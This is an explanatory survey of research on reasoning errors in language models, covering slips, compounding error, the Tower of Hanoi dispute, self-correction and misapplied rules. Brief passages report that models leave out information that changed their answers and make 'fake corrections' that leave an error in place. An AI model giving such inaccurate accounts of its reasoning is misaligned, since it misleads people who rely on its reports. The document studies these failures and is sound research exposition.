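A trace label is good evidence of what caused a wrong answer when the trace contains the error and the answer follows from it. Suppose a model multiplying 347 by 86 writes that 347 × 6 is 2,028, instead of 2,082, and gives the answer as 29,788. That answer is the sum of 2,028 and the correct 27,760, so the mistake in the trace is very probably the cause. If the software allows it, a tester can correct that line, let the model continue from there, and see whether it reaches the correct answer, 29,842.

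A label is only a hypothesis when it depends on something the trace doesn't mention, or on the model's stated reason for a choice. Under the codebook for ticket refunds, an error counts as a rule misapplication if the model never mentions that sale tickets are an exception. This convention is convenient, but Chen and colleagues found that models often leave out information that changed their answers, so the omission is weak evidence that the exception played no part. Labels for knowledge-based mistakes have a similar weakness, because a trace may look like an attempt to work out a new method when the model is adapting a solution it saw many times in training.

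In these cases the tester has to fall back on the behavioral tests, whatever reasons the traces give.

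## How slips change when a model reasons in writing

Written reasoning should affect slips more than any other type of error, but it could make them either rarer or more common. Writing out the partial products of 347 × 86 makes each step easier than computing the whole product in a single pass, but it also gives the model more numbers to get wrong.

Researchers have found slips in wrong traces since they began sorting them by hand. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that made the technique popular, Wei and colleagues judged 46 percent of 50 wrong solutions to school math problems to be almost right, apart from a miscalculation, a misplaced number or one missing step. The other solutions showed a misunderstanding of the problem or were incoherent. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) sorted 601 wrong traces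 into six types of error and found that errors near the start of a trace typically carried through to the end.

### How small errors compound

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and one error ruins the result, it completes *t* steps with probability *p*ᵗ. At 99 percent accuracy per step, 100 steps succeed only about 37 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.366). The number of steps that a model can complete with a success rate of *s* is

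*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*

For a success rate of 50 percent, the formula gives 69 steps at 99 percent accuracy and 693 steps at 99.9 percent. A small improvement in single-step accuracy can therefore make the feasible task ten times longer. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that short tests can fail to show large gains on long tasks.

The formula assumes that each step has the same chance of error regardless of earlier steps, and that the model never corrects an error. Sinha and colleagues state both assumptions and offer the formula only as an illustration. It overestimates the model's performance if one error makes the next more likely, and underestimates it if the model corrects itself.

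### A task in which only execution can fail

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary of common five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more of the words and must add their numbers to a running total. In one example, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the total is 57. Then "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32) bring it to −39. Because the prompt supplies the plan, any error other than a wrongly formatted answer is a slip, meaning a failure to carry out a plan.

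The first experiment gave seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models one word per turn and allowed no written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99 percent per turn, 86 percent of its runs would still have been free of errors after 15 turns.

Models had difficulty keeping track of the total. They were almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up words or only had to add two numbers. They did slightly worse when they had to keep a running total of numbers given in the prompt, and much worse when they also had to look the numbers up. A person who made errors like these would still know how to add but would be losing their place.

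The models also became less accurate as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as right if the model added the new number correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With an entirely correct history, the models still did worse than on the first turn, so length alone reduces accuracy. Errors in the history reduced it further, an effect Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfectly accurate at turn 100 when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made them less accurate. This is possibly because training rewards a model for continuing text in the most likely way, and text full of errors is most likely to continue with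 more errors.

Turning on reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models, whose accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove it, so the benefit may come from training on correct final results. But the software also deletes Qwen3's earlier reasoning traces, and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the conversation also helped models without reasoning, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from no longer reading the errors. Asking the Qwen3 models to recheck their previous total hardly helped, partly because they made new arithmetic errors while checking.

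In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues gave the models all the words at once and measured the longest list each could add correctly at least 80 percent of the time. Without written steps, even the largest models they tested managed no more than six words. With reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 managed over 100, Gemini 2.5 Pro 120, Grok 4 384, Claude Sonnet 4 432 and GPT-5 2,176. All of these models now have successors. By the compounding formula, 80 percent success over 2,176 steps means about one uncorrected slip in 10,000 steps. Writing the steps down gave the models more chances to slip, but it made each step so much more reliable that they could add far longer lists.

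### Errors that vary from run to run

Most questions do not come with a ready-made plan, so researchers can't assume that every error is a slip. They can still check how much the errors vary. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, usually put each question to a model at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of total error that comes from variance. It is 0 if the model gives the same wrong answer every time, and it rises as the answers vary more.

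The invented theater examples show how this measure relates to slips. Model A gave the correct answer, £63, in 17 of 20 runs and £62 in the other three, so its average answer puts a weight of 0.85 on £63 and 0.15 on £62. With squared distance, one of the paper's measures, its bias² is 0.15² + 0.15² = 0.045 and its variance is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, so variance makes up 85 percent of its error. The table gives the same calculation for three other cases, with Model C's 18 wrong guesses split evenly among three amounts.

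| Case | Right answers in 20 runs | Bias² | Variance | Variance as a share of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: occasional slip | 17 | 0.045 | 0.255 | 85% |
| Capture error: old refund rate | 2 | 1.62 | 0.18 | 10% |
| Model B: misapplied rule | 3 | 1.445 | 0.255 | 15% |
| Model C: missing fact | 2 | 1.08 | 0.72 | 40% |

Variance includes guesses as well as occasional slips, and it misses slips that come from a strong habit. Model A's slips appear mostly as variance and Model B's misapplied rule mostly as bias, as one would hope. But the capture error, which is also a slip, looks even more consistent than the misapplied rule. Model C's guesses produce the most variance in the table, although it made no slips.

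Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science questions, programming tasks and other problems. Variance made up a larger share of the error on questions where the models reasoned longer. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. To check, the researchers divided the runs on each question by the length of the reasoning. The longer runs were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but variance made up more of their error.

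This doesn't prove that longer reasoning causes more slips, because runs may get longer once something has gone wrong. When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budget, accuracy improved and the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. That experiment is closer to turning reasoning on, and it weakly suggests that reasoning makes answers more consistent.

Hägele and colleagues wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They expect failures on long, complex tasks to resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal. Larger models were not reliably less erratic. In the Qwen3 family, the share of error due to variance fell with model size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones.

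### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most public argument about slips in reasoning models, though conducted without that term, began in June 2025, when Apple researchers published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). The paper tested models on puzzles of increasing size. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, it takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

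Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning counterpart V3. On small puzzles the models did as well or better without reasoning. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones accuracy fell to zero either way. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt made no real difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that these models may face fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning.

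In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply that credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, Lawsen (2025) blamed the design of the experiment. Some models had written that they would stop listing moves to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, several models usually got it right, though there were too few trials for firm statistics. Lawsen also pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles, pairs of actors and agents share a boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present. There is no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three.

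The objection about impossible puzzles was correct, and the revised Apple paper no longer relies on them. The objection about length is much weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, yet most models collapsed before nine. Eight disks take 255 moves, or only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledges this gap and suggests that the models stopped early. But Shojaee and colleagues replied that with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40, which stopping early can't explain.

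Later experiments also count against the length explanation. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) capped Tower of Hanoi answers at 30,000 tokens, and no output reached the cap. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks, although they ran only ten trials per setting.

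If length was not the cause, the models either had the wrong plan or made errors in carrying out the right one. Errors in carrying out a plan can compound enough to produce this kind of collapse on their own. The table shows how often a model would solve the puzzle if it got 99 percent of moves right.

| Disks | Moves | Chance of solving the puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
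| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 9 | 511 | 0.6% |

The model's ability is the same in every row. The number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk, so a small, constant rate of slips looks like a sudden loss of ability. At that rate, half of all first errors would fall within the first 69 moves, roughly where Shojaee and colleagues found them. If this explanation is right, asking for a few moves at a time wouldn't help much, because all 255 moves still have to be correct.

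Sinha and colleagues also consider these failures errors of execution, because the models follow the correct plan for many moves before going wrong. The algorithm experiment supports this view, since models should have improved more when given a plan if their problem had been the lack of one. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B without reasoning, on a puzzle with seven disks. The model moved correctly up to the 22nd move, then made an illegal move and continued with invalid ones. It declared the puzzle solved at move 63, although the solution takes 127 moves.

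Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slip rate seems to depend on the size of the puzzle rather than staying constant. The model solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time, well above the 73 percent in the table, and it went wrong earlier with 12 disks than with ten. Random token selection was not the main cause of slips, since DeepSeek-R1 solved 18 percent of the eight-disk puzzles at its normal temperature and none at temperature zero.

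The River Crossing failures need a label other than "slip". With six or more pairs and a boat for three, the puzzle cannot be solved, so failing to solve it is not an error. But models also failed with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves, and often went wrong by the fourth or fifth move. At 99 percent accuracy per move, they would have succeeded about 90 percent of the time. These errors look more like planning mistakes, though nobody has tested whether the models misapplied a rule or had none. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few such puzzles in training.

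These failures don't generalize well to other models or versions of the puzzle. In the tests by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It had the most trouble with five pairs and a boat for three, a much shorter puzzle with very few valid solutions.

The follow-up experiments settled most of the factual dispute about output length and impossible puzzles, and the evidence suggests that slips were the main cause of the Tower of Hanoi failures. The experiments didn't settle whether carrying out a long procedure reliably is part of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues think it is, while Sinha and colleagues treat execution as a separate ability. For someone choosing a remedy, that disagreement matters less than whether the model needs a better plan or more reliable execution.

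### Whether models correct their own slips

Reasoning models often correct errors that researchers plant in their traces. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted wrong steps and false facts, among other things, into correct traces from nine open models. Each model then continued from its altered trace eight times. Most models nearly always reached the right answer in a majority of the eight attempts, although the smallest did worse. The study used only problems that every model had already solved, so its results are weak evidence of how models would do on harder ones.

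Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help models recover from errors. They appeared in about 15 percent of sentences in ordinary traces and became more common right after an inserted error. When von Recum and colleagues had another model paraphrase the trace so far, keeping its content, the paraphrase contained less doubt. The reasoning models continued in the same confident style, and their accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. Recovering from a wrong step also took more text. Eight models wrote traces 9 to 32 percent longer than the originals, and the ninth wrote almost five times as much.

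Some corrections never appear in the trace. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic slips such as 3 + 4 = 6. On school math problems, three DeepSeek-R1 models ended their reasoning with a wrong result but still gave the right final answer in 55 to 78 percent of cases. They corrected the slip in writing less than 6 percent of the time. Qwen3-4B made written corrections in 43 percent of cases on these problems and 82 percent on harder ones.

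Models recover much less often from their own errors that last to the end of the trace than from planted slips. Phan and colleagues report a recovery rate of at most 1.9 percent, but this is a share of all runs, most of which contained no wrong conclusion. Among the runs whose reasoning ended in a wrong result, between 0 and 11 percent still gave the right answer. The comparison with planted slips is not entirely fair, because natural slips that a model corrected during its reasoning are not counted as wrong results. The errors that Allwood's participants left were selected in a similar way, since the participants had already fixed most of their slips.

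There is little evidence about which types of errors models correct. *CyberCorrect* (2026) provides 440 problems to test this. Most come with a solution that contains one planted error: an arithmetic error, a gap in logic or a false premise. For example, the premise that water always boils at 100°C ignores altitude and is close to a misapplied rule. A model can correct 3 × 12 = 48 by redoing the multiplication, but to correct the premise about water it has to question a familiar rule.

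*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) measured how often models correct planted errors within the trace. Models corrected the error in writing in 66 percent of cases on a sarcasm task and 54 percent on movie recommendations, but almost never in arithmetic or true-or-false logic, where they either followed the error or calculated the right value without mentioning it. Counting only written corrections would therefore make models seem worse at fixing slips than they are, so the low rates in arithmetic and logic don't necessarily contradict Reason's prediction that slips are easier to catch than mistakes.

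In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), Li proposes that stronger models correct a smaller share of their errors because they make fewer calculation errors and more errors in logic or in setting up the problem. When asked to check their answers, DeepSeek corrected 17 percent of its errors and the weaker GPT-3.5 corrected 27 percent. But DeepSeek made only 30 errors, too few to establish that the rates differ. Claude 3 Haiku's results contradict the explanation. It corrected the largest share of its errors, 29 percent, although only 37 percent of its errors were in calculation, compared with 62 percent for GPT-3.5. Each model labeled its own errors, and Li did not check those labels against human ones.

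An apparent correction may also leave the error in place. *FoE* (2026) classified how reasoning models dealt with errors in their traces. In the first solution within a trace, 67 percent of cases were true corrections and 32 percent were fake ones. In later solutions, fake corrections and refusals to correct outnumbered true corrections. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) likewise found that models rarely made substantive changes when reflecting on an answer they had already reached.

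However, a model can reach the right answer without correcting every slip. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 traces that contained an error but ended in the right answer. In eight of them, the model had repaired the error or made it while exploring an idea. In seven, the error concerned a side claim, and in another seven, numerical or algebraic errors were too small or too remote to change the answer. In the last two, the argument for the answer was wrong and the model was right by luck.

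## How rule misapplications change when a model reasons in writing

A slip often leaves a visible error in the trace, such as a sum that doesn't add up, but a misapplied rule may not. When Model B refunds 75 percent of an £84 sale ticket, it correctly calculates £63, so redoing the arithmetic doesn't reveal that the refund rule was misapplied. Written reasoning can help if it brings up the condition that makes the rule inapplicable. It can also hurt, because it gives the model more chances to find a familiar rule that it would not have used in a direct answer.

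### Questions with a tempting wrong answer

Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, gave 150 trick questions to people and to ten OpenAI models. In one, a colony of bats doubles every day and fills a cave in 60 days, and the task is to say how long it took to fill half the cave. The answer is 59 days, because the colony doubles once more on the last day. The tempting answer of 30 days comes from the rule that half of a job usually takes half the time, which holds for steady growth but not for daily doubling.

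GPT-3 usually gave the tempting answer. When the researchers added "Let's use algebra to solve this problem" to each question, the model wrote out steps every time. ChatGPT-4 normally wrote steps unprompted, so they asked it for the shortest possible answer with no explanation. The table shows the results in percent. The last column is calculated by subtraction where the paper doesn't give it.

| | Right | Tempting wrong answer | Other wrong answer |
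|---|---|---|---|
| People | 38 | 55 | 7 |
| GPT-3 | 5 | 80 | 15 |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28 | 29 | 43 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| ChatGPT-4, no written steps | 88 | 10 | 2 |

When GPT-3 reasoned in writing, its tempting but wrong answers fell by 51 percentage points, but its correct answers rose by only 23. The other 28 points were new errors, because the model often set up the algebra badly or made mistakes solving it. Counting only the tempting answers would make the improvement look more than twice as large as it was.

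Besides turning reasoning on, the instruction named a suitable method. *Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, used the generic "Let's think step by step" instead, and tempting answers fell only from 87 to 71 percent. The same pattern appears with questions that contain a false assumption, such as where whales have their gills. GPT-3 answered 72 percent of these as if the assumption were true, although it had the knowledge to reject it. Adding an instruction to check the question for invalid assumptions reduced the figure to 28 percent.

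Hagendorff and Fabi also removed the phrases that trigger the wrong rule. Without the word "doubles" or "triples", GPT-3 answered 98 percent of the growth questions correctly. This doesn't mean that it reasoned better, because halving the time is presumably the right method once the doubling is gone. The model may have applied the same rule as before, as Model B does on full-price tickets.

ChatGPT-4 still got 88 percent right without written steps, which suggests that the steps account for only a small part of its resistance to these traps. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this ability to a well-developed intuition, and they produced something similar in GPT-3 by showing it solved examples. On one type of question, two examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 2 to 92 percent. Those questions can be solved by repeating a number from the text, so the model had probably learned a habit that fit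 them better.

### Stronger models and human fallacies

*Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (Richardson, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), later presented at ICLR 2026, found that misapplied rules do not simply disappear as models improve. The study tested 38 models on 383 logic problems, generated using a psychological theory that predicts people will draw a particular wrong conclusion on each one.

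According to the theory, people treat information as a question with several candidate answers, and when a new fact seems to favor one, they drop the others too early. Suppose that either Mary has an ace and another player has a king, or John has a queen and another player has a jack. Sally has a king. It doesn't follow that Mary has an ace, because Sally's king is compatible with John's queen, but 60 percent of people in one experiment said it did. Eliminating alternatives is a good rule when the new fact contradicts them, but Sally's king only resembles the first alternative more closely than the second. Similarity is one of the two defaults that Reason described.

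The models gave logically correct answers 41 percent of the time on average, and accuracy was unrelated to a model's general strength, as rated by users on the Chatbot Arena website. Among wrong answers, the share that matched the predicted human fallacy tended to rise with model strength, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.36. Richardson and colleagues found no significant relationship between strength and fallacies as a share of all answers, so the correlation doesn't show that stronger models commit more fallacies.

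It also does not show what reasoning does, because the researchers gave all the reasoning models the same budget of 2,400 thinking tokens and did not run them with reasoning off.

Reversing the order of the premises, which doesn't affect what follows from them, turned 20 to 88 percent of fallacies into correct answers, depending on the model. Rerunning the original problems would also have corrected some of them, but the reduction was statistically significant for most models. Many of the fallacies therefore came from the way the problem was presented.

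Earlier results are mixed on whether models make the same errors as humans. *Humans in Humans Out* (Koralus, 2023) reports that human-like fallacies rose from 18 percent of answers in GPT-3 to 34 percent in GPT-4. But *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* found that most wrong answers to classic tests of human bias were not the errors humans make. GPT-3.5 gave the human-biased answer most often, in 22 percent of cases.

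These findings may be less contradictory than they look. In the tests by Hagendorff and colleagues, the smallest models mostly gave confused answers, and the tempting answer became common only once models were good enough to understand the question. To misapply a rule, a model must have learned the rule and must recognize something that looks like a case for it. As a model makes fewer errors of other kinds, misapplied rules could easily become a larger share of the errors that remain.

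### Science questions with misleading notes

Zhao and colleagues made the best direct comparison by switching reasoning on and off in two small models, Qwen3-8B and Hunyuan-7B, on 6,828 school science and language questions. With no extra information, reasoning changed 10.91 percent of all Qwen's answers from wrong to right and 1.05 percent from right to wrong. For Hunyuan, the figures were 20.45 and 7.50 percent.

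Qwen has a correction rate of 80 percent and an overthinking rate of 1.2 percent, while Hunyuan's rates are 68 percent and 10.7 percent. Reasoning clearly helped both models overall, but 44 percent of the errors Hunyuan still made with reasoning on were on questions it had answered correctly without it.

Zhao and colleagues then put short notes before the questions, some helpful, some irrelevant and some false. One question describes a restaurant where nobody goes anymore because it is too crowded, and the model must choose whether this is an apostrophe or a paradox. A misleading note defines a paradox as an exaggeration for emphasis. In Reason's terms this is a bad rule, and the experiment tests whether reasoning helps a model reject such rules. The table gives accuracy in percent.

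| Notes supplied | Qwen, off | Qwen, on | Hunyuan, off | Hunyuan, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4 | 96.2 | 70.1 | 83.1 |
| One misleading | 76.2 | 79.9 | 69.7 | 71.2 |
| Two misleading | 74.9 | 77.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8 | 93.0 | 74.4 | 83.3 |

With two misleading notes, Qwen lost 19 points with reasoning on and 11 with it off. Hunyuan lost 21 points with reasoning on and 6.5 with it off. Zhao and colleagues call the drop catastrophic and argue that reasoning reinforces the error. "Catastrophic" seems too strong. The models had more right answers to lose with reasoning on. A bad rule in the prompt wiped out most of the benefit of reasoning, but accuracy was still higher with reasoning on in 25 of the 26 comparisons. The exception was Hunyuan with two misleading notes, where accuracy was about a point lower with reasoning on.

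How far the models were at fault is also debatable. The notes came before the question as background, and Zhao and colleagues mention no warning that some might be false. When a correct note accompanied the misleading one, both models with reasoning on recovered most or all of the loss, so they could evidently choose the better rule when they saw both.

*Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) ran a related test on newer models, measuring how much a source influenced the answers of three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B with reasoning on and off. In both modes, a source with a nonsensical method had almost no influence, while one with impossible statistics had about as much as one with valid statistics. Reasoning slightly increased the influence of plausible-looking sources on two of the Claude models and reduced it on the third. On this evidence, reasoning neither makes models generally more gullible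 nor leads them to check a source's numbers.

Zhao and colleagues propose five causes for the answers that reasoning spoiled in the test without notes: dwelling on a side issue, misapplying or overextending a correct rule, reasoning correctly but giving the wrong final answer, relying on a false fact, and failing to choose between several lines of reasoning. Rule misapplication and dwelling on side issues were prominent in both models, and Hunyuan also made many factual errors. These labels are rough evidence because Zhao and colleagues don't report how well labelers agreed or how many of the spoiled answers would have changed in a rerun.

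### The right rule in the wrong place

The *KLEAR* study by Kim and colleagues examines the rule errors that remain after a model has reasoned. It covers 5,808 wrong answers from three Korean models, all with reasoning on. In 1,401 of these answers, or 24 percent, the model stated the right rule but misjudged its scope, a condition or an exception. In only two answers did the model use the right formula and inputs but get the calculation wrong, although most of the questions required little calculation.

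In one example, a model must identify the method an investigator used to recover a fire accelerant. The investigator sealed fire debris in a warm container, hung activated carbon in the space above it, and later put the carbon in solvent for analysis. The correct answer is adsorption, because the carbon captured the vapor. The Korean model A.X K1 correctly described each candidate method and identified the adsorption, but it chose the headspace method, which analyzes the gas above a sample, because the carbon had hung in that space. When the researchers supplied the definitions of all four methods, it switched to solvent extraction, which was also wrong. It answered correctly only after they added that the principle of recovery, not the location, determines the method.

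This question belongs to one of the matched sets described earlier, in which application failures rose from 37.3 to 76.9 percent of errors as the questions got harder. The number of application failures also seems to have risen, from roughly 33 per 100 answers on the middle version to 55 on the hardest, given that the three models averaged about 46 and 28 percent correct on those versions.

Many of these errors persisted even when the model was given the necessary rules. With the rules supplied, the seven reasoning models that Kim and colleagues tested answered 83 to 100 percent of the middle-difficulty questions correctly, but only 63 to 94 percent of the hardest. Adding statements about how the rules apply fixed 15 of the 22 errors that Claude Sonnet 5.5 still made on the hardest questions, but caused five new ones. The strongest model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 93 percent on both the middle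 and hardest versions in the matched sets without any help.

The rise to 76.9 percent deserves some caution because it depends on GPT-5.4's labels for why each answer was wrong, and *KLEAR* reports no human check of them. For a separate set of labels, which rated how hard the knowledge in each question was to apply, two human raters agreed with a kappa of 0.60, and GPT-5.4 agreed with them at 0.69. More importantly, *KLEAR* varies the question but not the reasoning mode, so it shows that models still misapply rules when they reason, but not how many misapplications reasoning removed or created.

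### Familiar puzzles with one condition changed

Changing one condition works well as a test on famous puzzles, because their solutions appear many times in a model's training data. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) tested eleven models on 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. The models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered versions, often because they reproduced the memorized solution.

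*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) altered famous puzzles to make them trivially easy. Even reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution about a fifth of the time, and most of the tested models' solutions contained something left over from the original. All the models did better when the same easy problem had a different setting and wording, so they could solve it, but its resemblance to the famous puzzle misled them.

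*BrainBench* (2026) found the same weakness in everyday questions with an unstated physical constraint, such as whether to walk to a car wash. Models averaged 40 percent on these questions.

A model can misapply a rule by looking for a trick in a plain question. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) gave nine models riddles and questions that sounded like riddles but had a plain answer. The models got 85 percent of the riddles right but only 51 percent of the plain questions. On half of the plain questions, they looked for an inventive reading that wasn't needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly avoided this, but the other eight models did it on more than a third of the plain questions. More deliberation won't necessarily help with this error, because the error consists of deliberating in the wrong way.

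*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) reports that reasoning models are significantly more likely than non-reasoning ones to replace a stated condition with a familiar pattern. This is the clearest claim that reasoning entrenches rule errors. However, the paper compares separately trained models, so the difference may come from their training rather than the reasoning itself.

### Finding a hidden rule

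In *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025) make a similar claim about games. They asked eight models to work out the rules of chess, poker, dice and blackjack games from short records of play. Some rules were standard and others were invented, such as one that moves a chess piece in a straight line and then one square diagonally. Most models identified over 90 percent of the standard rules. On one invented chess rule, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55 to 65 percent of the time, while their reasoning counterparts were right less than 25 percent of the time.

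Finding an unknown rule is closer to knowledge-based work, but many of the failures came from misapplied rules. In three reasoning models, the most common cause was "math overuse", which means doing arithmetic on things that are not quantities, such as card suits or chess pieces. It caused 40 to 61 percent of the failures, depending on the game and the model.

Jin and colleagues offer a simple mathematical account of how a bad start can get worse. Let *e*ₖ be the distance between the model's belief and the right answer after step *k*. Then

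*e*ₖ = (1 − *γ*ₖ*α*ₖ)*e*ₖ₋₁ − *γ*ₖ*ε*ₖ

*α* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well the step's sub-question bears on the right answer, *γ* is how far the step changes the belief, and *ε* is random noise. With no noise and *γ* at 0.5, an *α* of 0.8 removes 40 percent of the remaining error at each step, leaving about 8 percent after five steps. An *α* of −0.2 increases the error by 10 percent at each step, making it 61 percent larger after five. Asking what the cards add up to when the rule concerns their suits would be a step with negative *α*. These values are invented, and a tester can't determine *α* from a trace, so the formula is better for explanation than for prediction.

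This experiment also compares separately trained models that are not well matched. Jin and colleagues ran a version of DeepSeek-R1 with 32 billion parameters, far fewer than DeepSeek-V3 has. They also gave the reasoning models a template for proposing and checking rules, worked examples without arithmetic, and a limit of 1,000 tokens. With these changes, the reasoning models did better than the non-reasoning ones in most games, which suggests that reasoning itself was not the problem.

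### Reasoning past the right answer

A model can also reach the right answer partway through a trace and then end with a wrong one. In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) cut traces off after every line and made the model answer each time. They called it harmful overthinking when the model was right at some point but wrong at the end. Unlike the overthinking rate, this measure compares different points within a single run.

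On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, reasoning raised Qwen3's accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. On another 22 percent of the questions, the model had the right answer partway through but ended with a wrong one. Some of those right answers must have been luck, since a model that switches between four options for 125 lines will often reach the right one. Caldarella and colleagues reply that in their tests with images, harmful overthinking was more common on questions without options (24 percent, compared with 11 percent on questions with options), where lucky guesses are rarer.

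They also had another model classify 4,842 of these reversals, all from questions with images. Calculation errors were never the largest group for any model or test, and most reversals came from misreading the image or from faulty logic. The "logical" category doesn't correspond to misapplied rules, because it covers any unjustified change of answer, while choosing the wrong formula counts as a calculation error. In one example, a model contradicted itself without misapplying a rule. It correctly answered that krill would decline if gulls disappeared, then switched to herring, although its explanation said that herring would increase.

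Ending each trace early, once the answer had stayed the same for five lines, lowered average accuracy from 66.5 to 64.3 percent and raised harmful overthinking from 10 to 18 percent.

### Which rule errors reasoning repairs and which it entrenches

Reasoning seems to correct a misapplied rule when the written steps conflict with the tempting answer. A model that writes down that the bats double between day 59 and day 60 is unlikely to answer 30 days. A correct rule in the prompt can also conflict with the tempting answer, which is probably why Zhao and colleagues' helpful notes offset most of the damage from the misleading ones.

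Errors are hard to remove when the misapplied rule determines what the model writes from the start. If the model mistakes an altered puzzle for the famous version, or a card suit for a number, every later step can follow correctly and nothing will look wrong. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) suggests that the form of the trace affects such errors. When asked for 6 + 3 in base 7, where the answer is 12, a model would normally work straight through without revisiting its steps. Making it begin with a word such as "Okay", which tends to lead to a trace that does revisit them, improved performance on such questions by up to 60 percent.

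The evidence that reasoning repairs rule errors is stronger than the evidence that it entrenches them. Hagendorff and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues each compared the same model with and without reasoning, and both found that reasoning helped overall. Most of the evidence that reasoning makes rule errors worse comes from comparing separately trained models, and the altered puzzles and *KLEAR* show only that such errors persist. So when a question involves a known exception to a rule, it makes sense to leave reasoning on and also ask the model whether the rule's condition holds. With GPT-3, at least, telling the model what to check worked much better than a general request to think step by step.

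## How missing facts and unfamiliar problems respond to reasoning

Telling a model what to check can help it recall an exception it already knows, but checking should not produce a fact it never learned. Model C had never seen the theater's refund terms, so it could only guess at them. However, many facts that seem to be missing are stored in the model, and written reasoning is surprisingly good at retrieving them.

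### Stored facts that the model can't recall

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish facts that a model never stored from facts that it stored but can't recall. One of their examples is that Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that can't say which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk may never have learned this fact. But if it can say where Oasis first played, it has stored the fact and can recall it only when the question names the band.

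The WikiProfile test contains 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, which is probably in every large model's training text. To check whether a model has stored a fact, the test gives the model the article up to the answer. The model then either continues the sentence or answers a question about the fact. The fact counts as "encoded" if the model is right in more than half of eight attempts on either prompt.

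To count as "known", a fact must pass the same threshold on each of four ordinary questions asked without the article. For example, two might ask for the venue given the band, and two for the band given the venue. Calderon and colleagues always measured encoding with reasoning off, so that the model couldn't work the answer out, and measured knowledge with reasoning both on and off. These measurements give five profiles.

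| Profile | Encoded | Known, reasoning off | Known, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding failure | No | No | No |
| Recall failure | Yes | No | No |
| Direct recall | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Recall with thinking | Yes | No | Yes |
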